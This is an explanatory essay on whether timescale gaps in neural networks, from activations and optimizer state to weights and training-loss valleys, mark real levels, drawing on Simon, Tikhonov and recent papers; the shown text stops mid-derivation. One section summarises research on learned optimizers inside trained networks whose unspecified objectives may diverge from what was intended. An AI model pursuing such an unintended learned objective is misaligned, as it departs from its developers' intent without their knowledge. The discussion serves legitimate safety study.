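# Timescale gaps in neural networks: where they exist, where they close, and whether they mark stable levels

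## What changes in a neural network, and how fast?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using many stored numbers, which are set from data by a procedure called training. Its parts change at very different rates. Some numbers change with every word the network processes, others change only during training, and the notes that an AI agent keeps in files may last for months. A timescale gap exists when one group of quantities settles quickly, another settles slowly, and none settles at a rate in between. Physicists rely on such a gap when they treat the gas in a cylinder as settled at every moment while the piston slowly moves. A gap may or may not also mark a real boundary between two levels of a system. The economist Herbert Simon approached this question through what he called near-decomposability, which means strong interaction within parts and weak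 interaction between them.

### The parts of one small model

GPT-2 small has most of these parts at a manageable size. It is a language model, which means that it takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). OpenAI released it in 2019 as the smallest model in its GPT-2 series, and it is cheap to study. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train it from scratch on a single server in 90 minutes.

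This GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its 12 layers represent each token by 768 numbers, according to the Mintlify documentation for nanoGPT, a short program for training models of this design. A forward pass runs a text through the layers from first to last, and the numbers it produces along the way are activations. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. When the model is in use, each layer stores two sets of activations for every earlier token, a "key" and a "value" of 768 numbers each, and uses both to process each new token. The context window, the stretch of tokens the model can use at once, is 1,024 tokens long, so a full window has about 19 million cached numbers.

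*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) notes that the weights of a standard network stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. For a long time, researchers built networks almost entirely from these two kinds of variable. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues saw no good reason for this restriction, since synapses in the brain change at many speeds. They proposed "fast weights" that change more slowly than activations but much faster than ordinary weights.

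Training moves the weights in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of text, runs a forward pass and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which lists for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weights downhill. In the simplest version the rule is

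new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 small with batches of 480 blocks of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate that rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps. The run lasted 10,000 steps. Between one change of the weights and the next, then, the model computed activations for 491,520 tokens.

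Most training programs also store numbers that are neither weights nor activations. Adam, the optimizer in that run, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients (the momentum) and another of their squares, and uses both to compute the next step. These averages make up the optimizer state. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a gradient continues to affect them. At every step the optimizer multiplies the old average by a factor β, commonly 0.9 for the momentum, so a batch's contribution to the momentum halves in about seven steps.

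A language model can improve at a task while its weights stay frozen by using material in its context window. This is called in-context learning. For example, a capable model shown a few English words with their French translations, then an English word alone, will often supply the French. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that the term should cover any use of earlier text to better predict later text, even working out what a pronoun refers to. This broad definition fits an early measure of in-context learning, which is how much lower the loss is on tokens late in a document than on tokens near its start.

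A model loses what it gains from text in its context window once that text leaves the window. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. The weights store what the model learned in training, and nothing in the window changes them. Fine-tuning does change the weights, by training the finished model further, usually on less data. External memory keeps information without changing the weights. An agent, a language model set up to take actions over many steps, writes notes or records to files and later loads them back into its context window, so the information lasts as long as the files do.

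### Three meanings of speed

One of these parts can be "fast" in at least three senses. Update frequency is the number of times a component changes per unit of time. Behrouz and colleagues rank the parts of a model by update frequency, counting every update regardless of its size. Step length is how far one update moves the component. Relaxation time is how long a quantity takes after a disturbance to close about 63% of its distance to equilibrium, so that the remaining distance has shrunk by a factor of *e*.

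Two rules are enough to show that these come apart:

- A: at every tenth step, move half of the remaining way to the target.
- B: at every step, move one ten-thousandth of the remaining way.

B changes ten times as often as A, but after 20 steps A has covered three quarters of the distance in two moves, while B has covered 0.2% in twenty. A's relaxation time is about 14 steps, and B's is 10,000. Sorting the two by update frequency would therefore wrongly rank B as faster.

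Ordinary training contains the same mismatch. AdamW, the usual variant of Adam for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is a setting called weight decay. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) showed that a weight under this rule is a running average of its past updates that reaches back roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ for language models. Common settings and the batch size of Liu and colleagues give the following times.

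| Quantity | Updates per step | Relaxation time in steps | The same in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (β = 0.9) | 1 | about 9.5 | 4.7 million |
| Average of squared gradients (β = 0.95) | 1 | about 19.5 | 9.6 million |
| Weight (η = 0.0006, λ = 0.1) | 1 | about 16,700 | 8.2 billion |

The update frequency is the same in every row, but the weight's timescale is about 1,750 times as long as the momentum's, and longer than many small experiments. At these settings, more than half of each weight's random starting value would still be in the average after 10,000 steps.

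The figure of 16,700 steps is rough. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the learning rate varies over a run, so its value at any one moment does not determine how much an early update still contributes at the end. They also concede that the averaging picture ignores how each update depends on the current weights. This omission is serious for a relaxation time, because if a disturbance pushes the weights in a direction where the loss rises steeply, the gradient may push them back long before weight decay has a noticeable effect. So 1/(ηλ) measures how long old updates linger, but some displacements will settle much sooner.

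Step length can also be misleading. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, so, as Wang and Aitchison explain, its updates are about the size of the learning rate whether the gradients are large or small. Movement also doesn't always produce progress. Liu and colleagues compare training to travelling down a river valley, where the weights bounce quickly between steep hillsides while moving slowly along the riverbed. A single step may be mostly bouncing, which cancels out over many steps.

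### Gaps by design and gaps from the dynamics

Some gaps exist because an engineer wrote them into the training program. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) describes a network of small modules joined by attention mechanisms, which control what information passes between the modules. An inner loop updates only the modules in use, and an outer loop updates only the attention parameters, over stretches of experience four times as long. The researchers chose the factor of four, which is set in the code and can be changed. The frozen weights of a released model are an extreme case, since they stay fixed only because someone has stopped training them.

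Other gaps would arise with no schedule at all. Liu and colleagues reduce the river valley to a loss with two variables,

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½ a(y) x²,

where x is the position across the valley, y the position along the river, c(y) the height of the riverbed and a(y) the steepness of the walls. Plain gradient descent updates x and y at every step with the same learning rate. But each step removes a fraction ηa of the displacement across the valley, so x settles in about 1/(ηa) steps. Take η = 0.001. If the curvature a is 100, that comes to ten steps, whereas a direction with a curvature of 0.1 needs 10,000. Halving the learning rate doubles both times and leaves the separation ratio, the slow time divided by the fast one, at 1,000. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) uses the same loss, takes the relaxation time of x to be far shorter than that of y, and averages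 x out to get an equation for y alone.

This two-variable loss has the difference in curvature built in, so it explains how a gap could arise, but only measurement can show whether a real network has one. Investigators can easily agree on a designed gap, but their agreement is about the training program and may reveal nothing about the network. The times in the table above are closer to designed than measured, because they follow from the values someone chose for β, η and λ.

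### Phases in sequence and processes at the same time

A separation ratio compares two relaxation times within one running system, so a short fine-tuning phase that follows a long pretraining phase does not count as a fast process. The model card *pretraining priors d26 sft* (2026) documents a small language model pretrained on 7.35 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on conversations for 466 steps, or about 488 million tokens. Fine-tuning used a fifteenth as many tokens, but it adjusted the network's weights after pretraining had ended, so no slower process was running alongside it.

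*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares fine-tuning with meta-learning, or learning to learn. In meta-learning, an inner loop fits a model to the examples of one task, and an outer loop adjusts the inner loop's settings across many tasks. In these terms, pretraining followed by a quick fine-tuning phase is a single iteration of the outer loop with a single base task. Over many iterations, the outer loop has a pace that one can compare with the inner loop's, but a single iteration leaves little to compare.

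Processes that run at the same time can also influence each other. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) first trained a network on many sorting tasks until it could learn a new one from examples in its context. They then gave it further tasks and let it learn in context and in its weights simultaneously. When a single feature decided the category and the examples of one category came before those of the other, in-context learning was almost perfect from the start, so few errors remained to drive weight changes. When the category depended on two features together, in-context learning failed, and the larger errors changed the weights more. The success of the fast process therefore determined how much the slow one changed the weights, so the two were not independent despite their large difference in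 speed.

### Base optimizers and learned optimizers

One reason to look for timescale gaps comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Training fits this definition because it searches for weights that give a low loss, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a second optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer" or, more plainly, a learned optimizer.

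The worry is that nobody specifies the learned optimizer's objective. Training selects whatever objective did well on the training data, and what that objective favours may differ from what was intended on other data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors. They also offer a loose analogy to evolution, in which selection for reproductive success produced human brains, but people pursue other goals and sometimes decide against having children. In that case the two processes run at very different speeds, since selection works over generations and a person can make a plan in seconds.

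Work on meta-learning found a similar arrangement in artificial networks. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) describes earlier meta-learning research as learning at two time scales, rapid within a task and gradual across many. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) argue that one learning algorithm, by adjusting weights, can create a second that runs entirely in the activations. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this inner algorithm can go on learning after researchers freeze the weights. The inner algorithm can also differ greatly from the one that produced it. For example, *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) reports that the inner process needs few examples and the outer process needs many. This difference led to a proposal to tell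 the two apart by speed, assigning slow variables to the base optimizer and fast ones to the learner inside the network. An investigator could then find the boundary without first deciphering the network's algorithm.

Speed alone does not show that a process is a separate optimizer. Momentum settles over about ten steps, far sooner than the weights, but it is part of the base optimizer. Activations change with every input in an ordinary image classifier, which Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of a network that is generally not an optimizer. Their definition depends on whether the internal algorithm performs a search, so a fast process may not qualify even if it learns.

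Sorting variables by name, as weights or activations, works no better. In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) replaced each weight of a network with the state of a tiny recurrent network, one that feeds its own output back in. In their experiments, about 2,400 shared parameters govern some 257,200 state values. They also got the states to carry out backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, just by running the system forward. The system computes each state as an activation but uses it as a weight. Sorted by relaxation time, the states would count as fast variables, since they change with each example while the shared parameters stay fixed.

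## When do two speeds make two levels?

Whether a fast variable and a slow one make two levels depends on how they act on each other as well as on their difference in speed. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) derived the difference in speed from the strength of the interactions inside a system.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has its own temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than another. After several days the whole building has nearly one temperature. After those first hours, one thermometer in each room is enough to follow the rest.

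Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. He claimed that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. For example, a room's temperature depends on the average temperatures of neighbouring rooms, not on the temperature of each cubicle in them. The fast variables are the differences between cubicles in the same room, and the slow variables are the room averages. Weinberger points out in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that the rooms count as independent only on a short enough timescale.

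A matrix makes "weak interaction" precise. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of difference, with the cubicles listed room by room. The large entries then form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small bound ε. Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems have this property, and fewer still if ε must be tiny, but he thought it common in nature. He also allowed that systems without it might escape our understanding. In one of his examples, from chemistry, a typical covalent bond, which holds a molecule together, has an energy of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while a hydrogen bond, which can link one molecule to another, has about 10. Economies fit less well. Most industries depend mainly on a few others, but consumption has strong ties to nearly all of them, so Simon had to loosen the definition to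 allow for this one subsystem.

### Why weak links leave a gap

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already proved both claims for linear systems. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, sets out the theorem for systems that move at random from state to state, which he needed for analysing queues in time-sharing computers. If the row x(t) lists the probability of each state at step t, then

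x(t+1) = x(t) Q, with Q = Q* + εC.

Q* contains only moves within blocks, C brings in the moves between blocks, and ε sets how frequent those are.

The eigenvalues of Q determine the speeds. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of probabilities that keeps its shape and is multiplied by λ at every step. A pattern with λ = 1 never fades, while one with λ between 0 and 1 has a relaxation time of −1/ln λ steps, which is about 50 steps for λ = 0.98 and about one step for λ = 0.4.

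When ε is zero, no probability leaves any block, so each block keeps its share forever and Q* has one eigenvalue of exactly 1 per block. The other eigenvalues are smaller because they belong to differences within a block, which fade. When ε is raised slightly, the eigenvalues move only a little, because they change continuously with the entries of the matrix. One stays at exactly 1 because the total probability cannot change. The others that started at 1 drop just below it, and the rest remain near their old values. The timescale gap is the empty stretch between the eigenvalues close to 1, of which there is one per block, and the rest.

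The theorem also covers the patterns themselves. If ε is small enough, the fast patterns are nearly those of isolated blocks, which gives Simon's short-run claim. In the slow patterns, the states of each block keep almost the same proportions they would have reached in isolation, so one number per block is enough to describe the long run. Courtois follows Simon and Ando in dividing the history into four stages. The blocks move towards their own equilibria, stay there for a while, drift with their internal proportions nearly intact, and finally reach the equilibrium of the whole system. The time the blocks take to settle hardly depends on ε, but weaker links can delay the drift arbitrarily long. The argument can also be repeated at a higher level, with blocks in place of states.

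*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same sequence using powers of the matrix, which give the probabilities after many steps. The rows within each diagonal block soon become identical, so the starting state inside the block no longer matters. The starting block itself stops mattering only much later.

The theorem guarantees that some small enough ε exists for any desired accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether a given system's ε is that small. It also shows that weak links produce a gap, but not that every gap comes from weak links. Slow variables can arise without any weak link, as in a single row of a hundred cubicles with identical partitions. The slowest pattern, with one end of the row warm and the other cold, takes about 4,000 times as long to fade as the fastest, in which warm and cold cubicles alternate. But a large ratio between the slowest and fastest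 variables is no evidence of a gap. In this row, the second slowest pattern takes a quarter as long as the slowest, the third a ninth, and so on, with no empty range in between.

### Four states in two pairs

A system with four states can show how the gap closes. The states form two pairs, (A1, A2) and (B1, B2). At each step, the system switches to the other state in its pair with probability 0.3, crosses to the matching state in the other pair (from A1 to B1, for example) with probability c, and otherwise stays where it is. The eigenvalues are 1, 1 − 2c, 0.4 and 0.4 − 2c.

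The eigenvalue 1 − 2c corresponds to the difference in probability between the pairs. At every step, each pair passes a fraction c of its probability to the other, so this difference shrinks by a fraction 2c. The eigenvalue 0.4 comes from the same calculation within the pairs, 1 − 2 × 0.3. The remaining eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern in which A1 and B2 have too much probability and A2 and B1 too little. Moves within pairs and moves between pairs both shrink this imbalance.

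For c = 0.01 the eigenvalues are 1, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.38. The relaxation times are therefore about 50 steps between the pairs and about 1 step within them. If the system starts in A1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 48.1% | 47.1% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 34.1% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
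| 200 | 25.4% | 25.4% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

By step 5 the two A states have almost equal probability, and less than 5% of the probability has moved to the other pair. From then on, the total probability in each pair describes the system almost completely.

For c = 0.2 the eigenvalues are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the relaxation times are about 2 steps and 1 step. Two steps after a start in A1, the four probabilities are 38%, 30%, 20% and 12%. By then 32% of the probability has crossed to the other pair, while the probabilities within each pair are still unequal. The pairs never settle internally before they mix with each other, so the chain no longer has two levels, even though a move within a pair is still one and a half times as likely as a move between pairs.

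At c = 0.2 the pair totals still follow an exact rule, because both states of a pair lose the same fraction to the other pair, so a perfect summary can exist without any gap. But if only A1 and B1 are linked, the loss from pair A depends on how much of its probability is in A1. If the states within a pair settle quickly, that share will be about half. Courtois's aggregation method averages over these settled shares and gives a slow eigenvalue of 1 − c. For c = 0.01 this is 0.99, close to the exact value of 0.9902. For c = 0.2 it is 0.80, but the exact value is 0.86, so the method predicts a relaxation time of 4.5 steps when the real one is 6.7. When the loss from a pair depends on how its probability is divided between its states, the summary works only if that division settles much faster than the pairs exchange probability.

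### A fast equation and a slow one

The slow variables in Simon's building are averages over its cubicles. A network's weights are not averages of its activations, and the influence between them is lopsided. Every activation depends strongly on the weights, while one batch of text moves the weights very little. Courtois mentions an extension of the theorem, by Ando and F. M. Fisher, to systems in which links may be strong in one direction as long as the feedback is weak. Singular perturbation theory handles the lopsided case more generally, because it does not require linear equations. It starts from a pair

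dx/dt = f(x, y),  dy/dt = ε g(x, y),

where x is fast, y is slow and ε is small. Hold y fixed, and x may come to rest at a point where f(x, y) = 0. These resting points, taken for all values of y, form the critical manifold. When y moves slowly, x follows it closely, and the system drifts along a slow manifold that lies near the critical one.

In the system dx/dt = y − x and dy/dt = −εx, the variable x approaches the current value of y in about one unit of time, and y slowly falls. The critical manifold is the line x = y. For ε = 0.01, the slow manifold is the nearby line x = 1.01y, and the relaxation times are 1.01 and 99. At ε = 0.25, both relaxation times are 2, and above that value x and y oscillate together and decay at one common rate. So the gap disappears even though the coefficient in the slow equation is still a quarter of the one in the fast equation.

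Tikhonov (1952), in *Systems of differential equations containing small parameters in the derivatives*, proved when one may replace the full system by its drift along the manifold. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Differential equations with small parameter* gives his main conditions:

- With y fixed, the resting point of x is isolated from any others.
- The resting point is stable, so x returns to it after a small disturbance, and this is true for every value of y in the region under study.
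- The starting value of x lies in the basin of attraction, the set of values from which x moves to this resting point and not to another.

As ε shrinks, the true solution then approaches the simplified one, except during a short initial period, the boundary layer, when x moves quickly from its starting value to the manifold. F. Hoppensteadt later corrected a small error in the original proof.

The theorem covers only a finite stretch of time. *Analytical Studies of Quasi Steady-State Model in Power System Long-Term Stability Analysis* (2013) gives a version for unlimited time under stronger conditions, including that the solution of the slow equation exists for all later times and converges to a stable equilibrium. *When can a population spreading across sink habitats persist?* (2023) applies the theorem to environments that jump suddenly from one regime to another, and requires the old resting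 point to lie in the new one's basin of attraction at every jump. Replacing a released model's weights with a new version is closer to such a jump than to a slow drift.

### When the fast part does not settle

Tikhonov's conditions can fail in several ways, such as when x moves towards the resting point in some directions and away from it in others. The solution then usually has no limit as ε shrinks, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Without that limit, no simplified slow equation describes the system from an ordinary starting point.

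A milder failure occurs when x keeps oscillating. The slow part may still respond only to the average over a cycle, in which case that average can replace the oscillation. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* prove that for periodic oscillations the averaged equation has an error of order ε for times of order 1/ε, which is long enough for y to change substantially. Averaging allowed researchers to compute the motion of the solar system over several hundred million years, whereas direct numerical integration was reliable for a few thousand years at most. Over longer times the method generally fails. This weaker kind of settling matters for neural networks because new input keeps arriving, and the activations may have a steady average without ever coming to rest.

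The manifold may also lose its stability as the system drifts along it. *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026) analyses a model in which small deviations from the critical manifold change at the rate 1 − s², where s is the position along it. Deviations fade if s is above 1 or below −1. Their relaxation time is a third of a time unit at s = 2, nearly 5 units at s = 1.1, and infinite at s = 1. The fast part slows down as the system approaches s = 1, so the gap narrows although ε has not changed. Beyond that point there is no nearby resting state, and the system can jump suddenly out of its slow drift. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) defines a critical transition as this kind of switch from stable slow motion to fast motion.

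A similar problem could arise in the river valley of Liu and colleagues. If the steepness a(y) of the valley walls fell to zero somewhere downstream, nothing would push the weights back to the riverbed there, and the upstream division into fast and slow directions would no longer hold.

### How much separation is enough?

Tikhonov's theorem, like Simon and Ando's, describes what happens as ε becomes small. In *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, Bousquet and Slotine (2015) instead derive a critical value that can be calculated for a particular system. They assume that the fast part is contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially, at a rate of at least β. This is a stronger assumption than the existence of a stable resting point, because it rules out a second one.

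In return it gives an explicit error bound. If a disturbance of size at most d acts on a contracting system, the distance R between the disturbed and the undisturbed path obeys

R(t) ≤ χ R(0) e^(−βt) + χ d/β,

where χ is a constant that reflects how one measures distance. The system forgets its starting error, and the lasting error is proportional to the disturbance.

Bousquet and Slotine then treat the weak coupling between fast and slow parts as the disturbance. A deviation in the fast part shifts the slow part, which disturbs the fast part again. This feedback stays bounded if the slow part is also contracting, the coupling grows at most in proportion to the variables, and ε is below a critical value ε_c. After an initial period, the fast variables then stay within a distance of order ε of their resting points, and the simplified slow equation is accurate to the same order. The bound for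 the fast variables has 1 − ε/ε_c in its denominator, so it grows without limit as ε approaches ε_c.

The example is another building, with two floors and two rooms on each. Heat flows easily between rooms on the same floor and weakly between floors. An air conditioner connects one upstairs room with the room below it, but someone has swapped the two thermostats, so it pumps heat towards the warmer room. For one choice of heat-flow functions, the critical value ε_c is √2/7, or about 0.20. In simulations with ε at half this value, the building behaved as the simplified description predicts. At 2.5 times the critical value, it had several equilibria, which the description does not predict, and at 5 times the critical value it was often unstable.

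In the example, the fast part contracts at a rate of at least 1/2 and the slow part at a rate of at least ε/4. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a separation ratio of about 10 at the critical value of ε, about 4 where the extra equilibria appeared and about 2 where instability was common. These numbers apply only to this building. A system above the critical value may still behave well, because staying below it is sufficient but not necessary. For a hierarchy of several levels, Bousquet and Slotine expect the required separations to multiply.

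They also qualify Simon's claim that subsystems influence each other only in an aggregate way. The slow equation leaves out the rapid variation of each fast variable, but it may still depend on the value each one settles to, so a group average need not be enough. For the average to suffice, the variables must also be connected in a suitable pattern, which weak coupling does not guarantee. An investigator who finds a timescale gap must therefore check separately which summary of the fast variables affects the slow ones.

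### Networks whose links adapt

This applies most directly to systems in which the fast part is well behaved at every value of the slow part. This requirement is usually stated as normal hyperbolicity, which means that at every point of the critical manifold, each small deviation of the fast variables grows or shrinks at a definite exponential rate. Equivalently, no eigenvalue of the linearised fast equation has a real part of zero. *On fast-slow consensus networks with a dynamic weight* (2019) explains that if the manifold is also compact (closed and bounded), Fenichel's theory shows that the simplified fast and slow equations together describe the full system well near the manifold, provided that ε is small enough.

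Networks with slowly changing links generally break this condition. In *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, Berner, Gross and colleagues (2023) review systems in which node states and links affect each other. They give machine learning as a case where information travels through the network much faster than the weights change.

Their simplest example is a triangle of three nodes. Each node holds a number that moves towards the numbers of the other two. Two of the links have strength 1, while the link between nodes 1 and 2 has a strength w that changes slowly. The difference between nodes 1 and 2 shrinks at the rate 2w + 1, where 2w comes from their own link and 1 from the neighbour they share. If w falls to −½, the link drives the two nodes apart as strongly as their shared neighbour pulls them together, so the difference stops shrinking. An adapting link may well pass through this value, so Berner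 and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect normal hyperbolicity throughout, even in a network this small. The triangle can also have paths called canards, which are highly sensitive to small changes.

The condition fails only at particular values of w, and as long as w stays above −½ the difference always fades. Weights in neural networks do take negative values, but the triangle cannot show whether training takes them through a point where stability is lost. Normal hyperbolicity can hold everywhere even when the links adapt. *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (2026) reverses the speeds, making the links fast and the nodes slow, and lets each link relax linearly towards a value set by its two nodes. Every deviation then fades at rate 1, whatever the nodes are doing. *Compatibility of Higher-Order Slow-Manifold Reduction and Continuum Limits in Adaptive Networks*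 (2026) extends the result to the limit of infinitely large networks, with the same rate. Both cases resemble fast weights more closely than ordinary training.

Large networks and discrete steps also make the analysis harder. A network of N nodes can have up to N² slow links, and finding its critical manifold means solving a large system of nonlinear equations. If changes come in discrete steps, as they do in training, Berner and colleagues note that one first has to work out where the separation of timescales lies. Sometimes the modeller has built the separation in. In the Jain-Krishna model of chemical evolution, the program is written to run the amounts of all species close to equilibrium before it picks one of the scarcest and gives it new random links, so the fast part always settles before the slow part changes.

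### The four conditions

A division between a fast and a slow part is a level boundary only if it meets four conditions, which come from Simon's two claims and the requirements of these theorems.

1. An empty range separates the relaxation times of the fast part from those of the slow part. The range must be wide compared with the spacing of the times inside each part, which rules out the row of a hundred cubicles. No theorem supplies a minimum separation ratio for all systems.

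2. The fast part settles when the slow part is held fixed. It must do so at every value that the slow part takes, and from the states in which the system actually finds itself. A steady average is enough if the slow part responds only to that average.

3. The slow part responds only to a summary of the fast part. An investigator can test this by predicting the next change in the slow part from the summary, then adding details of the fast part to see whether the prediction improves. The four-state system with c = 0.2 passes this test and still fails condition 1.

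4. The division persists over the period of interest. The same variables must stay on the same side of it, and the other three conditions must continue to hold as the slow part moves. Investigators have to name the period before they test the division, since one that lasts for a single conversation may not last for a year of updates.

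## Do the weights split into fast and slow parts during training?

Training updates every weight of a network at every step, so fast and slow groups can only arise from how the loss responds to those updates. Most researchers look for these groups among directions instead of single weights. A direction specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others. Along some directions the loss rises steeply on both sides, and along others it hardly changes. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. As in the two-variable river valley, plain gradient descent with learning rate η removes a displacement in about 1/(ηa) steps if the curvature *a* is small, so a gap between relaxation times requires a gap between curvatures.

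### Progress hidden by bouncing

The river valley that Liu and colleagues reduce to the loss c(y) + ½a(y)x² comes from an earlier paper, *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024). It examines a schedule that raises the learning rate over a brief warmup, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. During the constant phase, the loss stays higher than in runs that lower the rate gradually. It then drops sharply as the rate falls, often ending below the loss of those other runs. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the weights move down the river during the constant phase, but that bouncing between the hillsides keeps the loss high and hides this progress.

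The two-variable loss shows how this could work. Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, so the position x across the valley follows

x(t+1) = (1 − ηa) x(t) − ησξ(t),

where ξ(t) is a fresh random number with variance 1 and σ is the size of the noise. The slope pulls x towards the riverbed while the noise kicks it away. When ηa is small, the two balance once the variance of x is about ησ²/(2a). On average, the weights then sit above the riverbed by

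½a × ησ²/(2a) = ησ²/4.

Halving the learning rate halves this extra loss once x has settled again. With a = 100 and η = 0.001, the extra loss gets most of the way to its new value in about five steps. The height of the riverbed, c(y), barely changes in that time, so the lower loss reflects progress the weights had already made along the riverbed.

The extra loss is therefore the same whatever the valley's curvature. In a steeper valley the weights bounce less far, but each unit of distance adds more loss, and the two effects cancel. Liu and colleagues compare this to the equipartition theorem in physics, by which every vibrating part of a warm body has the same average energy, however stiff its spring. The learning rate takes the place of temperature. They call this and similar parallels neural thermodynamic laws.

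Wen and colleagues also looked for the valley in language model pretraining. They computed the loss along the straight line between pairs of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would if they lay on opposite sides of the valley, but fell steadily between two from the final phase. They suspect that the steep directions come from tokens with many plausible alternatives and the flat ones from tokens that the earlier text almost determines. They reproduced the valley in a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it.

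Another experiment by Wen and colleagues bears on whether the two parts can move separately. If lowering the learning rate mainly calms the bouncing, training should be able to continue down the river with little harm when the rate is raised again. They tried this with language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, lowering the rate after 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens and raising it again after the first two. At each point, the model was about as good as one from a separate run they had tuned for that number of tokens.

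The paper's theorems assume a gap, and none of this establishes one. Near the river, curvature along it must stay below a small bound, and curvature in every other direction must exceed four times that bound. The theorems also assume the river is one-dimensional, so every direction except one counts as fast.

### Five million fast directions in GPT-2 small?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra loss is proportional to the learning rate in GPT-2 small. After its initial rise, the learning rate stayed at 0.0006 for 7,000 of the 10,000 steps and fell over the last 1,000 to a final value that differed from run to run. When this final value was large enough, the final loss was close to

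3.145 + 110 × final learning rate.

By this formula, a run that kept the learning rate at 0.0006 to the end would finish with a loss of about 3.211, of which the bouncing accounts for 0.066. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005. Liu and colleagues explain that lower final rates gave worse results because the rate fell too fast for the bouncing to shrink with it.

They used the slope of 110 to estimate the number of fast directions. If every fast direction adds the same extra loss, the number is the slope divided by one direction's share. They calculated that share with a formula for a simplified optimizer that moves x by exactly η at every step, which gives √(π/32) × σ per unit of learning rate. They estimated σ from batches at about 0.00007, so the share is about 0.000022 and the number of fast directions is about 5 million, or 4% of the model's 124 million.

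This number is calculated from the toy model, not counted directly. The run used Adam, but the formula leaves out Adam's momentum. The calculation also assumes the same noise in every direction. If the noise along the steep directions were twice the estimate, the number would halve.

A landscape without any gap could also produce the straight line. Because the extra loss does not depend on curvature, the count includes every direction steep enough to settle during the last 1,000 steps, and the rest may be far flatter or only slightly flatter. Liu and colleagues simulated a loss with 10,000 directions, with curvatures spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. After the learning rate had fallen, the steep directions all had about the same loss, and the flat ones had more because they had not finished settling. A longer final phase would let more directions settle there and raise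 the count, whereas with a real gap the count would stay the same over a range of lengths. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment with final phases of several lengths could test condition 1, that an empty range separates the relaxation times.

The best schedule for lowering the learning rate also depends on the curvature. For a single direction, Liu and colleagues derive a schedule that first cuts the rate in half and then lowers it as 1/(1 + t/h), where h = 2/(ηa). At a learning rate η of 0.001, h is 20 steps for a curvature a of 100 and 20,000 steps for a curvature of 0.1. One schedule would suit all the fast directions if their curvatures were close together.

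The two papers also disagree about how much of the network is fast. In the theorems of Wen and colleagues, every direction except one is fast, whereas Liu and colleagues put the fast share at 4%. Both results fit the picture of a river valley, so that picture does not determine where the boundary between fast and slow lies.

The bouncing can affect the drift as well. If the valley narrows downstream, the same bouncing costs more there, and on average this pushes the weights back upstream. The strength of the push is

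½a′(y) × (variance of x) = (ησ²/4) × a′(y)/a(y).

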